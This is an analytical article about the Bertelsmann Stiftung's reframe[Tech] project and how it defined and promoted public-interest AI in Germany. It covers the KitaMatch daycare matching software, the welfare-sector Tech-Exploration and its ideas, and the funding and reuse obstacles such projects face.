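# reframe[Tech] and public-interest technology: how a Bertelsmann Stiftung project defined and promoted gemeinwohlorientierte AI

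## What reframe[Tech] meant by public-interest technology, 2017 to 2022

reframe[Tech] – Algorithms for the Common Good is a project of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation in Gütersloh, Germany, which Reinhard Mohn, then head of the Bertelsmann media group, founded in 1977. The project's staff study how algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) affect society, and they argue that developers should build more of this technology for the public interest. The German word behind the name is *Gemeinwohl*, the good of a community as opposed to private or group interests. The project's English texts translate it sometimes as "common good" and sometimes as "public interest". Public-interest technology (*gemeinwohlorientierte Technologie*) is technology that people build and use mainly to meet a social need, with those affected involved, and not mainly for profit. Public-interest AI is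 the same idea applied to AI systems.

### From Ethics of Algorithms to reframe[Tech]

From 2017 to 2022 the Bertelsmann Stiftung ran Ethics of Algorithms, a predecessor to reframe[Tech], on the social consequences of automated decision-making. One of its working papers set four tasks: checking that the goals of algorithmic systems fit social norms, checking how the systems implement them, keeping a diversity of systems and operators, and creating the conditions, such as public understanding and state oversight, for uses that promote inclusion. In 2019 the team and the think tank iRights.Lab drew up the Algo.Rules, nine rules for designing such systems. A guide for public administration followed at the end of 2020.

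On 6 September 2022 Julia Gundlach and Lajla Fetic announced that the foundation was closing this project and starting a new one. Their launch statement, reframe[Tech]'s *Technology must be aligned with the common good* (2022), argues that although much had been published on the ethics of algorithms, in practice people still brushed the risks aside. It adds that developers built key technologies almost exclusively for economic purposes and efficiency, leaving their public-interest uses largely untapped. Gundlach and Fetic credited civil society with advancing the debate on small budgets, but found that many of its organisations spoke mainly of risks. Few described a digital future they wanted and how to reach it, and the money and skills to build one were often missing. The foundation's analysis of German press coverage, *Blinde Flecken beim Gemeinwohl* ("Blind spots on the common good"),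 offers the gaps in that coverage as one explanation for the widespread ignorance and unease about algorithms in Germany.

The programme had two priorities for the following three years. While the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, the team promised under "Mitigating Algorithmic Risks" to look for public-interest gaps in proposed regulation and to map approaches to AI governance across Europe. Most of the other plans under this priority concerned public administration. The team would campaign for a German register of the AI systems the state uses, and use surveys and a self-assessment tool to find out what officials need to know. It also planned psychological studies of why people trust automated decisions too much or reject them without good reason.

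"Harnessing Potential for the Common Good" was the newer half. The team promised to give civil society more worked examples, including foreign ones that might transfer to Germany, and to help it build its own skills. It planned to do this through the European AI Fund, a fellowship for welfare organisations (the non-profit providers of much of Germany's social care) and further work on an existing fellowship, The New New. Its plans for the wider "ecosystem", meaning the conditions under which anyone can develop such technology, were less specific. The team would identify the most urgent needs and use a participatory process to gather evidence on what could change. The programme therefore promised particular tools to public servants, but only an inquiry to organisations seeking money to build public-interest software.

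### Five criteria for a search

The launch statement uses "common good" throughout without defining it. The nearest thing to a definition came in 2023, when Gundlach looked back on two years of searching for public-interest AI in Germany. In Caritas' *Gemeinwohlorientierte KI*, an article for the Catholic welfare association, she described what the team had looked for:

- The application addresses a social problem.
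- Neither maximising profit nor raising efficiency comes first.
- Harmful effects, for example on the environment or on people's chances to take part in society, stay as small as possible.
- Transparency plays as large a role as possible.
- So does the participation of the groups affected.

These criteria were for a search, not a formal test. They have no thresholds or weights, and no body issues certificates based on them. Only the first two can rule an application out. Under the others, an application should have as much or as little of something as possible, so two careful people could disagree about the same software. The criteria were good enough for finding examples. The team found some applications where public administration and research meet, though most had never got past the idea stage.

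A foundation's reasons for excluding software made mainly for profit are easy to see. Excluding efficiency is more surprising, because a tool that saves a nursery manager two weeks of paperwork also seems to do some good. The case the team knew most closely best shows how it dealt with this.

### The allocation of daycare places

*Per Algorithmus zum Kitaplatz?* ("By algorithm to a daycare place?"; Gundlach, 2021), published more than a year before the launch, examined software that some German municipalities use to allocate daycare places. Since 2013 children in Germany have had a legal right to a place from their first birthday, but supply has not kept up. In 2019 almost half of parents with children under three wanted a place, but 34.3 percent of the children had one. Parents often apply to many centres separately, and the centres do not automatically learn when a family has accepted a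 place elsewhere, so their waiting lists are unreliable. Some parents apply to centres they do not want, accept a place, and then cancel when they get a better one. Families who know the procedures less well or speak little German often lose out. The German Children and Youth Foundation (DKJS, 2025) reports that parents who are at risk of poverty or speak another language at home still get a place less often than others with comparable needs.

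The Allensbach Institute, a polling firm, surveyed 1,286 people for the foundation in November 2020. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Factsheet Algorithmenbasierte Kitaplatzvergabe* (2021), 54 percent of parents with children under six said that problems with the allocation of daycare places were common. Of these parents, 52 percent would let a computer help decide or decide alone, but only 3 percent approved of it deciding alone. Forty-seven percent feared arbitrary decisions, for instance through personal connections, and thought an algorithm could prevent them. A short explanation of the procedure did little to persuade the sceptics.

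ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, has developed the KitaMatch software since 2017. It runs a version of the Gale-Shapley algorithm, a decades-old procedure for matching two groups according to their preferences. Germany already uses this algorithm to allocate university places in medicine and pharmacy. It follows fixed rules and does not learn from data, and Gundlach says it is not AI.

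In a small example, Centre A has two free places and Centre B has one. Both rank the children in the order Lea, Kai, Mia. Lea's parents prefer A, while Kai's and Mia's prefer B.

1. Centre A offers its places to Lea and Kai, and Centre B offers its place to Lea. The software, which holds the parents' wishes, keeps A for Lea and declines B. For Kai it provisionally keeps A, the only offer so far.
2. Centre B now offers its place to Kai. His parents prefer B, so the software accepts it and gives back the place at A.
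3. Centre A offers the free place to Mia. No centre has a place left to offer, and the provisional acceptances become final.

Mia's parents wanted Centre B, but its place went to a child with higher priority, so they have no grounds for complaint under the agreed rules. This is what ZEW means by a fair allocation. If Centre A had only one place, Mia would have no place at all, however well the software worked.

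Gundlach writes that parents should do best under this procedure by stating their true wishes. Matching theory supports this, but not in every case. An honest ranking is always safe for families when they apply round by round and the centres hold the applications. When the centres make the offers, as they do here, a family can occasionally gain by leaving its lower choices off the list. This isn't possible if all centres rank the children alike, as in the example. Gundlach's claim is therefore most reliable where centres keep to one common list of criteria, and less reliable where managers rearrange their rankings.

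Managers can deviate "for special reasons". Gundlach saw that an exception could help create a good mix of children in a group, but could also let favouritism and racism back in. She suggested requiring managers to discuss each deviation with the youth office and record it in writing.

The ranking itself matters more than the algorithm. Someone has to decide how many points a child gets for having two parents who work full-time, or a sibling at the same centre. If unemployed parents get fewer points, they may find it harder to look for work, and the software will repeat that disadvantage every year. Gundlach treats these as political questions that the people affected have to argue out among themselves, and she advises against imposing the system from above.

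In 2021, Gundlach wanted parents involved from the start, including those who had never applied for a daycare place. *Die KitaMatch-Software* (Sieker and Gundlach, 2023) describes a process that seems to fall short of this in Saerbeck, a municipality of about 7,000 people with six daycare centres. The youth office collected the centres' existing admission criteria, and the providers and centre managers agreed on a common core. The paper first mentions parents when they submit their preferences.

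The results were nonetheless good enough for seven municipalities in the district of Steinfurt to adopt the software. On Saerbeck's first "matching day", the centres filled every free place within an hour. The youth office and the managers reported clearer decisions and earlier certainty about the coming year. The evidence for these gains in efficiency and transparency comes from the people who run the procedure. Gundlach left open whether poorer children get more places and asked for scientific evaluation. She considered the time saved an important first step but said development should not stop there.

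Gundlach later gave a contrasting example in the Caritas article. A young entrepreneur told her about his personalised AI system for allocating daycare places. He had thought of it in the hospital shortly after his child was born, then gone straight to potential venture capital investors. He meant to speak to a daycare manager or a youth office but had not yet done so. Gundlach considered this "techno-solutionism", the writer Evgeny Morozov's word for the belief that technical tools can solve complex social problems.

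The founder had the same aim as ZEW, and both projects meet the first criterion. They differ in whom the developers asked, and when. Whether software serves the public interest therefore depends on how people make and introduce it as well as on its purpose.

KitaMatch has since moved closer to the market. The Bertelsmann Stiftung commissioned ZEW to spread the free, open-source software. ZEW's *KitaMatch* dates that project from December 2021 to May 2023. ZEW then spun off a company, MatchingTools GmbH, whose first product is KitaMatch. Users include Tübingen and Kaiserslautern. The spin-off announcement promises fairness and transparency, and also that some local authorities can cut staff. Gundlach's criteria do not rule out a company, but anyone applying them would have to reassess which goal comes first.

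### Who decides what the public interest is

Other German organisations were trying to pin down the same word. At the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, Züger, Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues (2022), in *Civic Coding*, interviewed 20 experts and studied ten projects. They name four preconditions that apply before any development starts. A team should know that ideas of the public interest depend on culture and refer to a particular public. It should start from a problem and a need, justify in public both its solution and its use of AI, and recognise people as equals. Eight requirements for the process follow:

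- deliberation and transparency
- participation through access, knowledge and digital skills
- a diverse team
- participatory design
- open data and code
- data ethics
- technical security and robustness
- reuse and sustainability

HIIG's list includes most of Gundlach's criteria in stricter form. Her "transparency" becomes a requirement for open code that outsiders can inspect and reuse. HIIG also requires projects to justify using AI at all, which her list does not. KitaMatch would easily meet both requirements, since it is open-source and does not use AI. HIIG's list further requires software to be secure and work accurately.

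Wikimedia Deutschland (2023), the German association behind Wikipedia, published its own eight requirements in June 2023. They apply to digital policy, above all to laws and funding programmes under political control, rather than to single applications. According to the English version, *Eight requirements*, policymakers should draft a project transparently and with effective participation. Its results should not harm third parties, and they should protect basic rights, reduce inequality, be open for others to use, and give access to infrastructure or services. The last requirement is continual review, because ideas of the public interest change.

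Wikimedia is also less strict about profit. Its staff consider the pursuit of profit alone incompatible with the public interest in practice, but they think a company can serve the public interest if its owners and competitors leave it free to pursue other goals. They also think one project can serve the public interest more than another, though nobody can put a number on the difference.

All three lists are open to the objection that *Gemeinwohl* is too vague to guide anyone. Wikimedia concedes that speakers in digital policy debates usually don't make clear what they mean by the term. As an example of the problem, its paper describes a German funding programme with special support for social enterprises. The programme's criteria for social purpose were broad, and the organisation running it reported that it had not yet rejected any application because of them.

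Züger and colleagues agree that no universal definition exists. Their reply draws on the political theorist Barry Bozeman, who in turn draws on the philosopher John Dewey. Bozeman defines the public interest as the outcomes that best serve the long-run survival and well-being of a social collective, understood as a public. The affected public has to work out what those outcomes are in each case by deliberating, which means weighing interests together as equals. Wikimedia explicitly adopts this definition. Gundlach's account of the daycare criteria is much the same, although she does not present it as a theory.

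The reply has merit, since a definition fixed in advance could hardly tell Saerbeck how to weigh a single mother's night shifts against another family's long journey to the centre. But the outcome then depends on who takes part. Wikimedia's review of the Mobility Data Space, a state-supported exchange for transport data, shows how this can go wrong. Most of its partners came from the car industry, and its articles named driverless cars among its objectives. Organisations with other ideas about transport were to join later, after the aims had been set to suit someone else. It would be hard to call the result of such a deliberation the public interest.

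Wikimedia therefore asks organisers to say beforehand how much influence participants will have, to seek out people without political connections, and to report afterwards what their contributions changed. Basic rights also limit what a majority may decide, as does the equality of persons in HIIG's version. These rules make deliberation more practical, but they do not cover what should happen when a fair discussion ends in disagreement. In the daycare case, somebody must still set the points before matching day.

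### The New New

The foundation first tried to bring in missing voices before reframe[Tech] existed. In November 2020 the Ethics of Algorithms team and the non-profit Superrr Lab invited applications for The New New, a European fellowship for people with ideas for a more inclusive digital society. They received about 300 applications. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The New New*, an advisory board chose twelve projects from nine countries, and each received money and coaching for six months. The 24 fellows included artists, technologists, writers and designers. One project worked on voice assistants that do not reinforce stereotypes, another worked on a platform for victims of domestic violence, and a third was a card game about the absurdities of technology.

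The fellows set the topics of three public workshops and could choose their own coaches at the organisers' expense. They wanted to exchange ideas with one another more than the organisers had expected, so the team added meetings. The round ended with an online event on 7 October 2021.

In reframe[Tech]'s review of the fellowship, from February 2022, the organisers acknowledged that a funder and the people it funds do not have equal power, and that projects often change considerably to suit the funder's wishes. To limit this, they chose the theme, stated it and the conditions at the outset, and left the design of each project to the fellows. Many of the chosen projects had existed before the fellowship and continued after it. The organisers saw this as a strength of the fellowship, because six months is a short time to build anything.

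## Trying the idea in welfare organisations, 2022 to 2023

In December 2022, three months after the launch, the foundation published *Potenziale eines Tech-Fellowships für die Freie Wohlfahrtspflege* ("The potential of a tech fellowship for welfare organisations"), a feasibility study for the fellowship it had promised to welfare organisations. Kassandra Becker and Susanne Bruch, who run a consultancy called work forward, wrote the study. Both had worked on digital projects at the German Red Cross. They asked how welfare organisations could use algorithms for their own purposes, and how their staff could learn to judge such systems. They held 26 interviews and 25 open conversations with people from the welfare sector, the federal government, technology companies and other fellowships.

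### Why welfare organisations

Germany's welfare organisations run nursing homes, advise migrants and teach first aid to expectant parents, among other things. They belong to six national associations: the Catholic Caritas, the Protestant Diakonie, the German Red Cross, the Workers' Welfare Association (AWO), the Central Welfare Board of Jews in Germany, and the Paritätische, which has no religious or party ties. Together they have more than 120,000 facilities and services. In 2016 about two million people worked in them, and another three million volunteered.

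Welfare organisations were an obvious place to start for a project that wanted those affected to take part in developing technology. Their staff know what vulnerable people need and can introduce developers to them, while companies outside the sector often lack that access. There was also plenty of room for new applications, since most organisations used software for administration and billing but very little in the care itself. Exceptions included a Red Cross home in Fulda that tried the robot Pepper, and a Diakonie project on planning shifts with AI.

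All the national associations that Becker and Bruch interviewed considered AI strategically important, but their regional and local branches faced obstacles to using it. Most branches are legally independent, and no association had a central purchasing office or a common IT strategy, so the branches had bought many different systems that mostly could not exchange data. Small branches often had no money for IT staff. Many employees could not fully use the software they already had, and they and their clients worried about sharing data and about automated decisions.

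Above all, people lacked concrete ideas for using AI. The interviewees suggested predicting falls or relapses, planning routes for home carers and sorting first enquiries in counselling, among other uses. But Becker and Bruch found these suggestions very abstract, and thought they came from pilot projects people had heard of rather than a need in their own work. Staff in the facilities saw the problems and the national offices had the technical knowledge, but the two were rarely combined.

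### The case for a fellowship

Becker and Bruch compared eight ways of changing this and gave each between zero and three points on eight criteria. Four criteria concern closeness to daily work: one-to-one support, direct use of new skills, applications that meet a real need, and the chance to try them out. Three concern reach, ease of access and low cost, and the last is publicity. Grouped in this way, their scores are as follows:

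| Instrument | Closeness to daily work (max. 12) | Reach, access and cost (max. 9) | Publicity (max. 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 12 | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| In-house software agency | 10 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| Mentoring | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Online platform for matching skills | 6 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| IT fund | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Training series | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Conference | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
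| Background study | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

The fellowship wins clearly, but largely because half the criteria reward closeness to daily work. If reach, access and cost counted double, it would lead mentoring by only one point. The scores are also the authors' own judgement, and both had been fellows in Work4Germany. That programme places experts from private companies in federal ministries for six months, according to DigitalService (2023), the federal government's digital unit.

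Becker and Bruch modelled the fellowship on its sister programme Tech4Germany, which has sent digital experts into federal authorities since 2018. One Tech4Germany team worked on a simplified tax return for pensioners. Tech4Germany lasts twelve weeks and produces prototypes, but Becker and Bruch wanted six months so that each team could finish with a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that people can use. DigitalService expects authorities applying to Tech4Germany to describe a problem that software can probably solve. Welfare organisations seldom had one ready, so Becker and Bruch added a six-week search for ideas, the Tech-Exploration, before the fellowship.

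In the Tech-Fellowship, two or three welfare employees would work on one idea with two or three IT experts who had at least three to five years' experience. For software that helps people reschedule their debts, the welfare employees might be a debt counsellor who knows the practice, an adviser from the district branch who knows the budget, and a digital officer from the regional association who knows how to get the product into other branches. The team would check whether the idea was feasible, build and test a prototype, develop the first usable version and plan its introduction. More experienced mentors would help with difficult questions.

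Under Becker and Bruch's conditions, the work should take the welfare team no more than 20 hours a week, and its committees needed time to approve the project beforehand. Lawyers from outside the associations should be available to advise on data protection and licensing. The IT experts needed access to enough data from the start, and nobody should treat them as cheap IT support. They should use and publish open-source code wherever possible. An idea had to be useful beyond a single branch, and the product had to pay for itself in the medium term, for instance through user fees or payments from local authorities.

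Becker and Bruch recommended choosing mainly larger organisations because the teams would need data skills and experience running projects. This would make success more likely but pass over the small branches that had the least IT support. They also warned against building complicated AI where simpler software, or no software at all, would solve the problem better.

### Six weeks in four organisations

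The Tech-Exploration took place in May and June 2023 with money from the Robert Bosch Stiftung, another German foundation. Becker and Bruch helped to run it and then described it, with the consultant Zamina Ahmad and the designer Christoph Hassler, in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Vom Problem zur Anwendungsidee* ("From problem to application idea"), a guide of October 2023. Thirty-three organisations applied. The organisers chose four on the basis of their motivation, the relevance of their field and how far they had already digitised their work:

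- Paulinenpflege Winnenden, which runs schools, workshops and housing for people with disabilities and autistic people
- Evangelischer Verein für Innere Mission in Nassau (EVIM), whose services include residential groups for young people
- Paritätischer Wohlfahrtsverband Niedersachsen, the Lower Saxony branch of the Paritätische, which supports self-help groups
- Therapieverbund Ludwigsmühle, which treats and advises people with addictions

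Each received two of the eight experts, who came from product management, software development and design. At the opening event the experts and the welfare staff agreed on ten "commandments". They would treat vulnerable people as experts on their own needs, collect only relevant data, look for harmful side effects in advance and leave final decisions to humans. The work then followed three two-week "sprints":

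1. The experts got to know the organisation through interviews. They treated the areas in which it hoped to use AI as hypotheses to check.
2. They visited facilities, followed employees through their working day ("shadowing") and held further interviews. Some of the original hypotheses could fall away here, and new problems could come up.
3. They ranked the problems, developed solutions and weighed the benefit of each against the effort. For this they used a form with fields for the data required, the costs and any alternatives without AI.

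The organisers wanted the teams to pursue only problems that an algorithm or AI could solve and whose solution would especially help clients. A team could note a badly designed form, but a better form was not the kind of result they wanted. This restriction is in tension with Becker and Bruch's own warning about unnecessary technology, and the guide suggests that later rounds could be more open.

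Organisations that want to repeat the exercise need at least 10,000 euros to pay two experts for six weeks. They also need to commit about 150 hours of their own time over that period, with about 15 hours a week for coordination and ten for staff in the field concerned. They need either a partner to design the process or an additional project manager, and six to eight weeks to prepare. The organisers learned the value of preparation from the first round, when the welfare organisations had too little time to arrange interviews and visits.

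### An AI assistant for addiction therapy

The four teams came up with 13 ideas, and each developed one in detail. The most ambitious and riskiest came from Ludwigsmühle's clinic for drug addiction. The clinic has long waiting lists, but only half of its patients complete treatment, and it discharges 30 percent for disciplinary reasons. Patients under great strain clash with one another, and therapists then have to decide whether someone who disrupts the group may stay. These decisions can take a long time and wear down the staff.

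The team proposed an "AI therapy management assistant". Staff would enter a patient's data, and the system would estimate how likely the patient was to drop out, which treatments were likely to succeed and how urgent they were. It would also point out special needs and possible further diagnoses. Therapists would take this information into account and make every decision themselves. The team hoped therapists would notice trouble earlier and choose more suitable treatment.

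Ludwigsmühle had a good basis for this, since it already recorded extensive data on its patients and their treatment in a standard form. But nobody had yet checked whether these data contained patterns that predict success. The system would need long training and testing, and its mistakes would directly affect vulnerable people. Some employees also doubted that AI would be much use to them. The team rated both the benefit and the effort as high.

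The clinic's records would also need careful handling. In many of the treatments that ended early, staff had discharged the patient. A system that learned from these cases would partly predict whom the clinic tends to discharge, and a high risk score might make the next discharge easier to justify. Records also don't readily show which treatments work. If therapists give extra sessions mainly to the patients they worry about most, those patients may still drop out more often than others, and the software's results could wrongly suggest that the sessions do harm. Leaving the decision to humans is a safeguard only if the therapists know about such errors and feel free to ignore the score.

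### Jobs, self-help groups and receipts

At Paulinenpflege, clients and staff discussed the future they would like. They described a world of standard procedures in which autistic people, for example, are quickly ruled out when they look for a training place. Their idea, KRAK•E, would suggest jobs based on a person's interests and abilities, and suggest to employers how to adapt a position. It is the only one of the four main ideas that involves change by the institution as well as the client. Before it could work, someone would have to collect data on both people and jobs, then develop and train the matching algorithm.

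The team in Lower Saxony interviewed group leaders and advice centres and surveyed long-Covid patients in Facebook groups. Many people had trouble finding a suitable self-help group. The team proposed a central database listing each group's topic, meeting place, contact details and rules. Groups could decide how much of this to make public. The database would be useful to the advice centres even without AI, and an AI search or a chatbot could be added later. The team expected that getting the organisations to change their procedures would be harder than programming the software.

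EVIM's idea was the easiest to carry out. When young people in its residential groups buy clothes or school materials, they hand the receipts to their carers. The carers type in the details, glue the receipts to paper, scan them and send them on. The accounts office and the regional management check them before they go to the youth office for reimbursement. The team estimated that this administrative work took just over 200 carers more than 30,000 hours a year, or nearly three hours a week each. With "Smarti", the young people would scan their own receipts, and the software would read the text, sort the receipts and pass them on. An open-source product, Smart Receipts, could already do much of this and needed only a connection to EVIM's system.

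Smarti is hard to reconcile with the project's criteria. Gundlach wrote in her article for Caritas that efficiency should not come first. In the same article, she listed the automatic reading of receipts among the ideas from the Tech-Exploration and said its purpose was to reduce bureaucracy for staff. According to the guide, Smarti would also give carers more time for the young people, who would learn to use digital tools and take on some responsibility for their spending. The team had not tested whether the young people would do so.

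Whether carers get more time for the young people depends on EVIM rather than the software. Thirty thousand hours are roughly the annual work of 18 full-time employees. Even if Smarti saved only half of that, EVIM's management could use the time for care or cut jobs. Taken literally, the efficiency criterion would probably exclude Smarti. It would make more sense to ask who benefits from the time saved, and to settle this before introducing the software.

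The aims of the other three ideas fit the criteria better. KRAK•E and the self-help finder concern people's chances to take part in society. The therapy assistant is meant to help more patients finish treatment, but it would also do the most damage if it went wrong. Of the four ideas, those with the most AI were the furthest from use. An organisation could have started soon on the other two, one of which needed a database and the other a receipt scanner.

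Teresa Staiger of the foundation and Becker had seen signs of this before the six weeks ended. In June 2023 they presented interim findings at an AWO barcamp, an informal conference where participants offer their own sessions. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's slides, the teams had found many problems that an algorithm could address, but bureaucratic hurdles often had to be removed before using one made sense. The organisations had a lot of data, though not always in usable form, and some of the people the tools were for had few digital skills. EVIM's receipts illustrate the point about bureaucracy, because the proposed process speeds up only the steps before the two internal checks and keeps the checks themselves.

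Hassler gives an example of how little technology may be enough. A charity wanted software to find volunteer interpreters for refugee shelters, which it had been doing with telephone lists. Within a week, two IT experts concluded that an algorithm in an Excel spreadsheet would do. Coordinating the volunteers then took an hour instead of a day.

### What came of the Tech-Exploration

The organisers surveyed about 15 participants before and after the programme. Beforehand, 80 percent of the experts said they knew very little about how AI could serve the public interest, and afterwards 85 percent rated their knowledge as high. Among the welfare staff, 43 percent said beforehand that they knew little about the opportunities and risks of AI in their work, and afterwards 67 percent rated their understanding as high. The participants noticed very little change in their organisations as a whole.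 This did not surprise the organisers after six weeks with two experts.

Bertelsmann Stiftung calls these results tendencies, not statistical proof, and even "tendencies" may overstate them. There were only eight experts and, judging by the percentages, five apparently answered the first survey and seven the second, so part of the change may reflect who replied. The participants also rated themselves, and the people who evaluated the programme had run it. The participants plausibly learned something from six weeks of close work together, but the survey cannot show how much, or whether mentoring or a training course would have taught them as well for less money.

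The foundation's board of advisers and the programme team considered the ideas promising, but the Tech-Exploration was mainly meant to prepare for the fellowship, which the foundation had hoped in December 2022 to pilot within months. The October 2023 guide called the fellowship only "possible" and presented the exploration as worthwhile even without one. Hassler advises organisations to have developers ready as soon as such a search ends. He puts the usual cost of a first usable version at 50,000 to 150,000 euros, excluding maintenance, which is at least five times the minimum budget for the two experts.

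In March 2024 the project was still advertising the guide and the ideas, but reframe[Tech]'s *KI in der Wohlfahrt* (2024) mentions no finished product. Caritas' *Haste mal 'ne Idee?!* describes only what the therapy assistant could do. No source reports that any of the 13 ideas became a product or that the six-month fellowship ran, although an organisation may have taken an idea further under another name.

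## Funding, scaling and the role of public administration, from 2023

The welfare organisations' unfinished ideas were typical of the field. In her article for Caritas, Gundlach wrote that most of the projects from the team's two-year search had stalled as ideas and ended in a "graveyard of failed projects" before becoming lasting applications. She did not say how many projects the team looked at or how many survived. In one of her more hopeful examples, the Digital Product School in Munich lent the German Red Cross a team with AI expertise for three months, but this produced only a prototype for finding emergency patients faster.

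### Gundlach's three remedies

Gundlach wanted technologists and welfare staff to learn each other's language. At the opening of the Tech-Exploration, the technologists had talked about "sprints" and "design thinking", and the welfare staff about social codes and umbrella associations. She thought these vocabularies reflected different ways of thinking, and that joint work could succeed only if both sides met as equals and were curious about each other.

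She also wanted the associations to share products so that local branches did not each build their own. She argued that most digital products improve when more people use them, just as a social platform becomes more attractive when friends join. Sharing would also save work in a sector short of staff.

The comparison with social platforms fits a central database of self-help groups, one of the ideas from the Tech-Exploration, because the database becomes more useful with every group that joins. It fits a receipt scanner less well, since the scanner works about as well for one children's home as for a hundred, although a hundred homes can share the cost. If a first usable version costs 100,000 euros, the middle of the range that Hassler gave, ten organisations would each pay 10,000 euros, plus the cost of connecting it to their own systems.

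Gundlach's last remedy was funding. Somebody has to pay for software before anyone can use it, and most of that money goes on developers' salaries. Welfare staff also have to spend working time making sure the product suits their work. Their organisations often had neither money nor people to spare, and the federal government was planning to cut its digital programmes for the sector. She called for loud appeals to politicians, but did not say how much money the sector needed or for how long.

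### Money for pilots

Züger and colleagues had warned of "pilot graveyards" a year earlier. The environment ministry had commissioned their study for Civic Coding, a public-interest AI initiative it runs with the labour and family ministries. They compiled 27 obstacles from their interviews. Because they selected projects for the case studies based on the projects' aims and progress, the study can show how projects survive but can't be used to estimate how many fail.

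Several of the obstacles appear only after a first version exists. Grants are short, and when they end there is often no plan for using or maintaining the software. An interviewee from the Mozilla Foundation complained of open-source AI tools that are abandoned within a year because a doctoral project has ended. Benjamin Seibel, head of CityLAB Berlin, thought volunteers could hardly develop AI. Projects benefited from the support of a larger organisation or from existing resources. Mozilla's Common Voice, which collects open data for training speech software, could draw on a large budget, and a project that predicts when city trees need water started with large existing datasets.

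Six of the study's 16 recommendations concern funding. The study recommends that funders support fewer projects for longer, without insisting on AI or novelty, and pay for maintenance and for the documentation that others need to reuse the software. It also recommends that they help new projects find an established organisation to join. This changes Gundlach's diagnosis somewhat. Some public-interest projects will never have a business model, so start-up money only delays their closure.

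In *Die Förderlandschaft für gemeinwohlorientierte KI* (2023), Stubbe and Krieger compared such complaints with the funding records. They found 60 programmes that mentioned AI in their aims and were open to applications in May 2023. Of these, 45 allowed projects on public-interest subjects such as health, education or the environment. They also found 1,084 current federal sub-projects with AI or machine learning in their titles, worth about 795 million euros in total, an average of about 730,000 euros each.

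Contrary to some experts' complaints, the grants were not always small and the programmes did not exclude particular legal forms. About half of the programmes accepted associations, municipalities or public bodies, which received 23 percent of the money. But the programmes funded concepts and pilots far more often than transfer and scaling, partly because the research ministry, which ran 21 of them, has a mandate to support research that is not yet close to the market.

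The public-interest share in this study is a generous estimate. Stubbe and Krieger sorted the sub-projects by title and assigned 300 to a public-interest subject. The largest group, with 111, was "work", which includes production methods designed around factory workers. They did not examine how hard it is to apply for funding. A small charity may be eligible but have nobody who can write the application or find partners for a research consortium.

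### Paying for the same software again

The best evidence for sharing comes from municipal software, most of which is not AI. *Nachnutzung digitaler Lösungen statt Modellprojekte* ("Reusing digital solutions instead of model projects"), a July 2025 paper by Großklaus of the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, examined federal funding in the parliamentary term that began in 2021. It found at least 29 programmes in eight ministries that had paid for software involving municipalities. Much of this software was very similar: mobility apps, data platforms, health apps and "digital twins" (virtual models of a town). The largest programme he lists, for smart cities, had 820 million euros. The only one with public-interest AI as its stated focus, the labour ministry's Civic Innovation Platform, had about 7.35 million.

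The funding rules lead to this duplication. A telemedicine app can improve rural health care, save car journeys and support the digital economy, so several ministries can each have a reason to fund one, and nearly all of them require projects to be new. A town that has finished one project can change the keywords in its application and apply to another ministry, but it seldom gets money for helping other towns adopt what it built. Politicians mostly judge a programme by whether it has spent its budget.

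As a result, most of the funded software is never used outside the town that developed it. Nearly 11,000 municipalities received no smart-city money, and only 388 of them used the programme's offers to learn from those that did. Großklaus also cites the Federal Court of Audit on online public services. The federal government had spent 500 million euros on services that were each to be developed by one state for all, and 95 percent of them were mostly used in a single state or municipality, or had become "investment ruins".

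Many ministries believed that the constitution allowed them to fund only model projects and left the spread of proven software to the states. Agora, which advocates reuse, commissioned a legal opinion that concludes that the federal government may fund reuse if the funding is temporary and municipalities keep enough freedom to decide. The opinion does not settle the law, but ministries can no longer treat the matter as obvious. Großklaus recommends that applicants prove that no suitable software exists before they get money for new development, and that grants for new development also cover the work of passing the software on.

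The state of Hesse already has a programme aimed at reuse, Brandenburg supports the reuse of particular software, and the cities of Kiel, Lübeck, Hildesheim and Bamberg are working on compatible tools for citizen participation. Nothing indicates that Gundlach's appeal prompted these efforts. Großklaus also warns that uncoordinated state programmes could produce incompatible systems.

Großklaus's findings support Gundlach's case for sharing but weaken the case for simply spending more. Under the existing rules, more money could well produce more pilots that nobody continues. Whether that matters depends on why they end, since pilots exist to find out which ideas do not work, and dropping bad ideas is no great loss. Großklaus believes that many of the municipal tools are good, but he also reports that evaluators seldom measure what a programme has achieved for people. Without such measurements,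 funders cannot tell which projects deserved to spread.

Projects also need customers once the grant runs out. *European Civic Technology and Citizen Participation in the Age of AI* (Saloranta and Roch, 2026) examines this problem in civic tech, which is software that helps citizens inform themselves, take part in politics or deal with government. Sanna-Kaisa Saloranta works for the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, and Stefan Roch works for the Bertelsmann Stiftung's democracy programme. The paper therefore comes from the same foundation as reframe[Tech], but not from the project itself.

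According to Saloranta and Roch, venture capital investors often avoid civic tech because they expect lower returns. Public buyers often favour large vendors and proprietary products, and many authorities have no clear procedure for joining the community behind an open-source tool. Providers also find that cities and countries interpret the same EU rules differently. Saloranta and Roch call for permanent funding, more work on combining existing tools, and procurement templates that cover maintenance as well as pilots. Their paper draws on earlier surveys and reports and on discussions at a Berlin conference in January 2026. This makes it a good guide to what people in the field say they need, but it does not measure how much each obstacle matters.

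### The state as user, supervisor and investor

reframe[Tech] had turned towards the state well before this. On 30 July 2024 Gundlach and Martin Hullin published Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Strategy update from reframe[Tech]*, a plan for the following eighteen months. They argued that a few technology companies dominated research, business and public debate on AI, while public and decentralised infrastructure remained a niche. They set the project four missions:

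- **Public digital infrastructure:** help to make digital infrastructure more decentralised, with strong public support.
- **AI skills in administration:** develop tools that officials can start using easily.
- **Workable regulation:** provide evidence for applying the EU's AI Act in Germany effectively and with little bureaucracy.
- **A welfare state able to innovate:** give non-profit organisations more opportunity to develop and adopt digital technology.

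Gundlach and Hullin wanted an "active state" that knows its power as a user of technology, sets fair rules and invests in critical areas. Officials would use AI in their own work, and public bodies would also have to supervise its use. The strategy therefore puts great weight on skills, because officials who don't understand a system can't choose it sensibly or check it properly.

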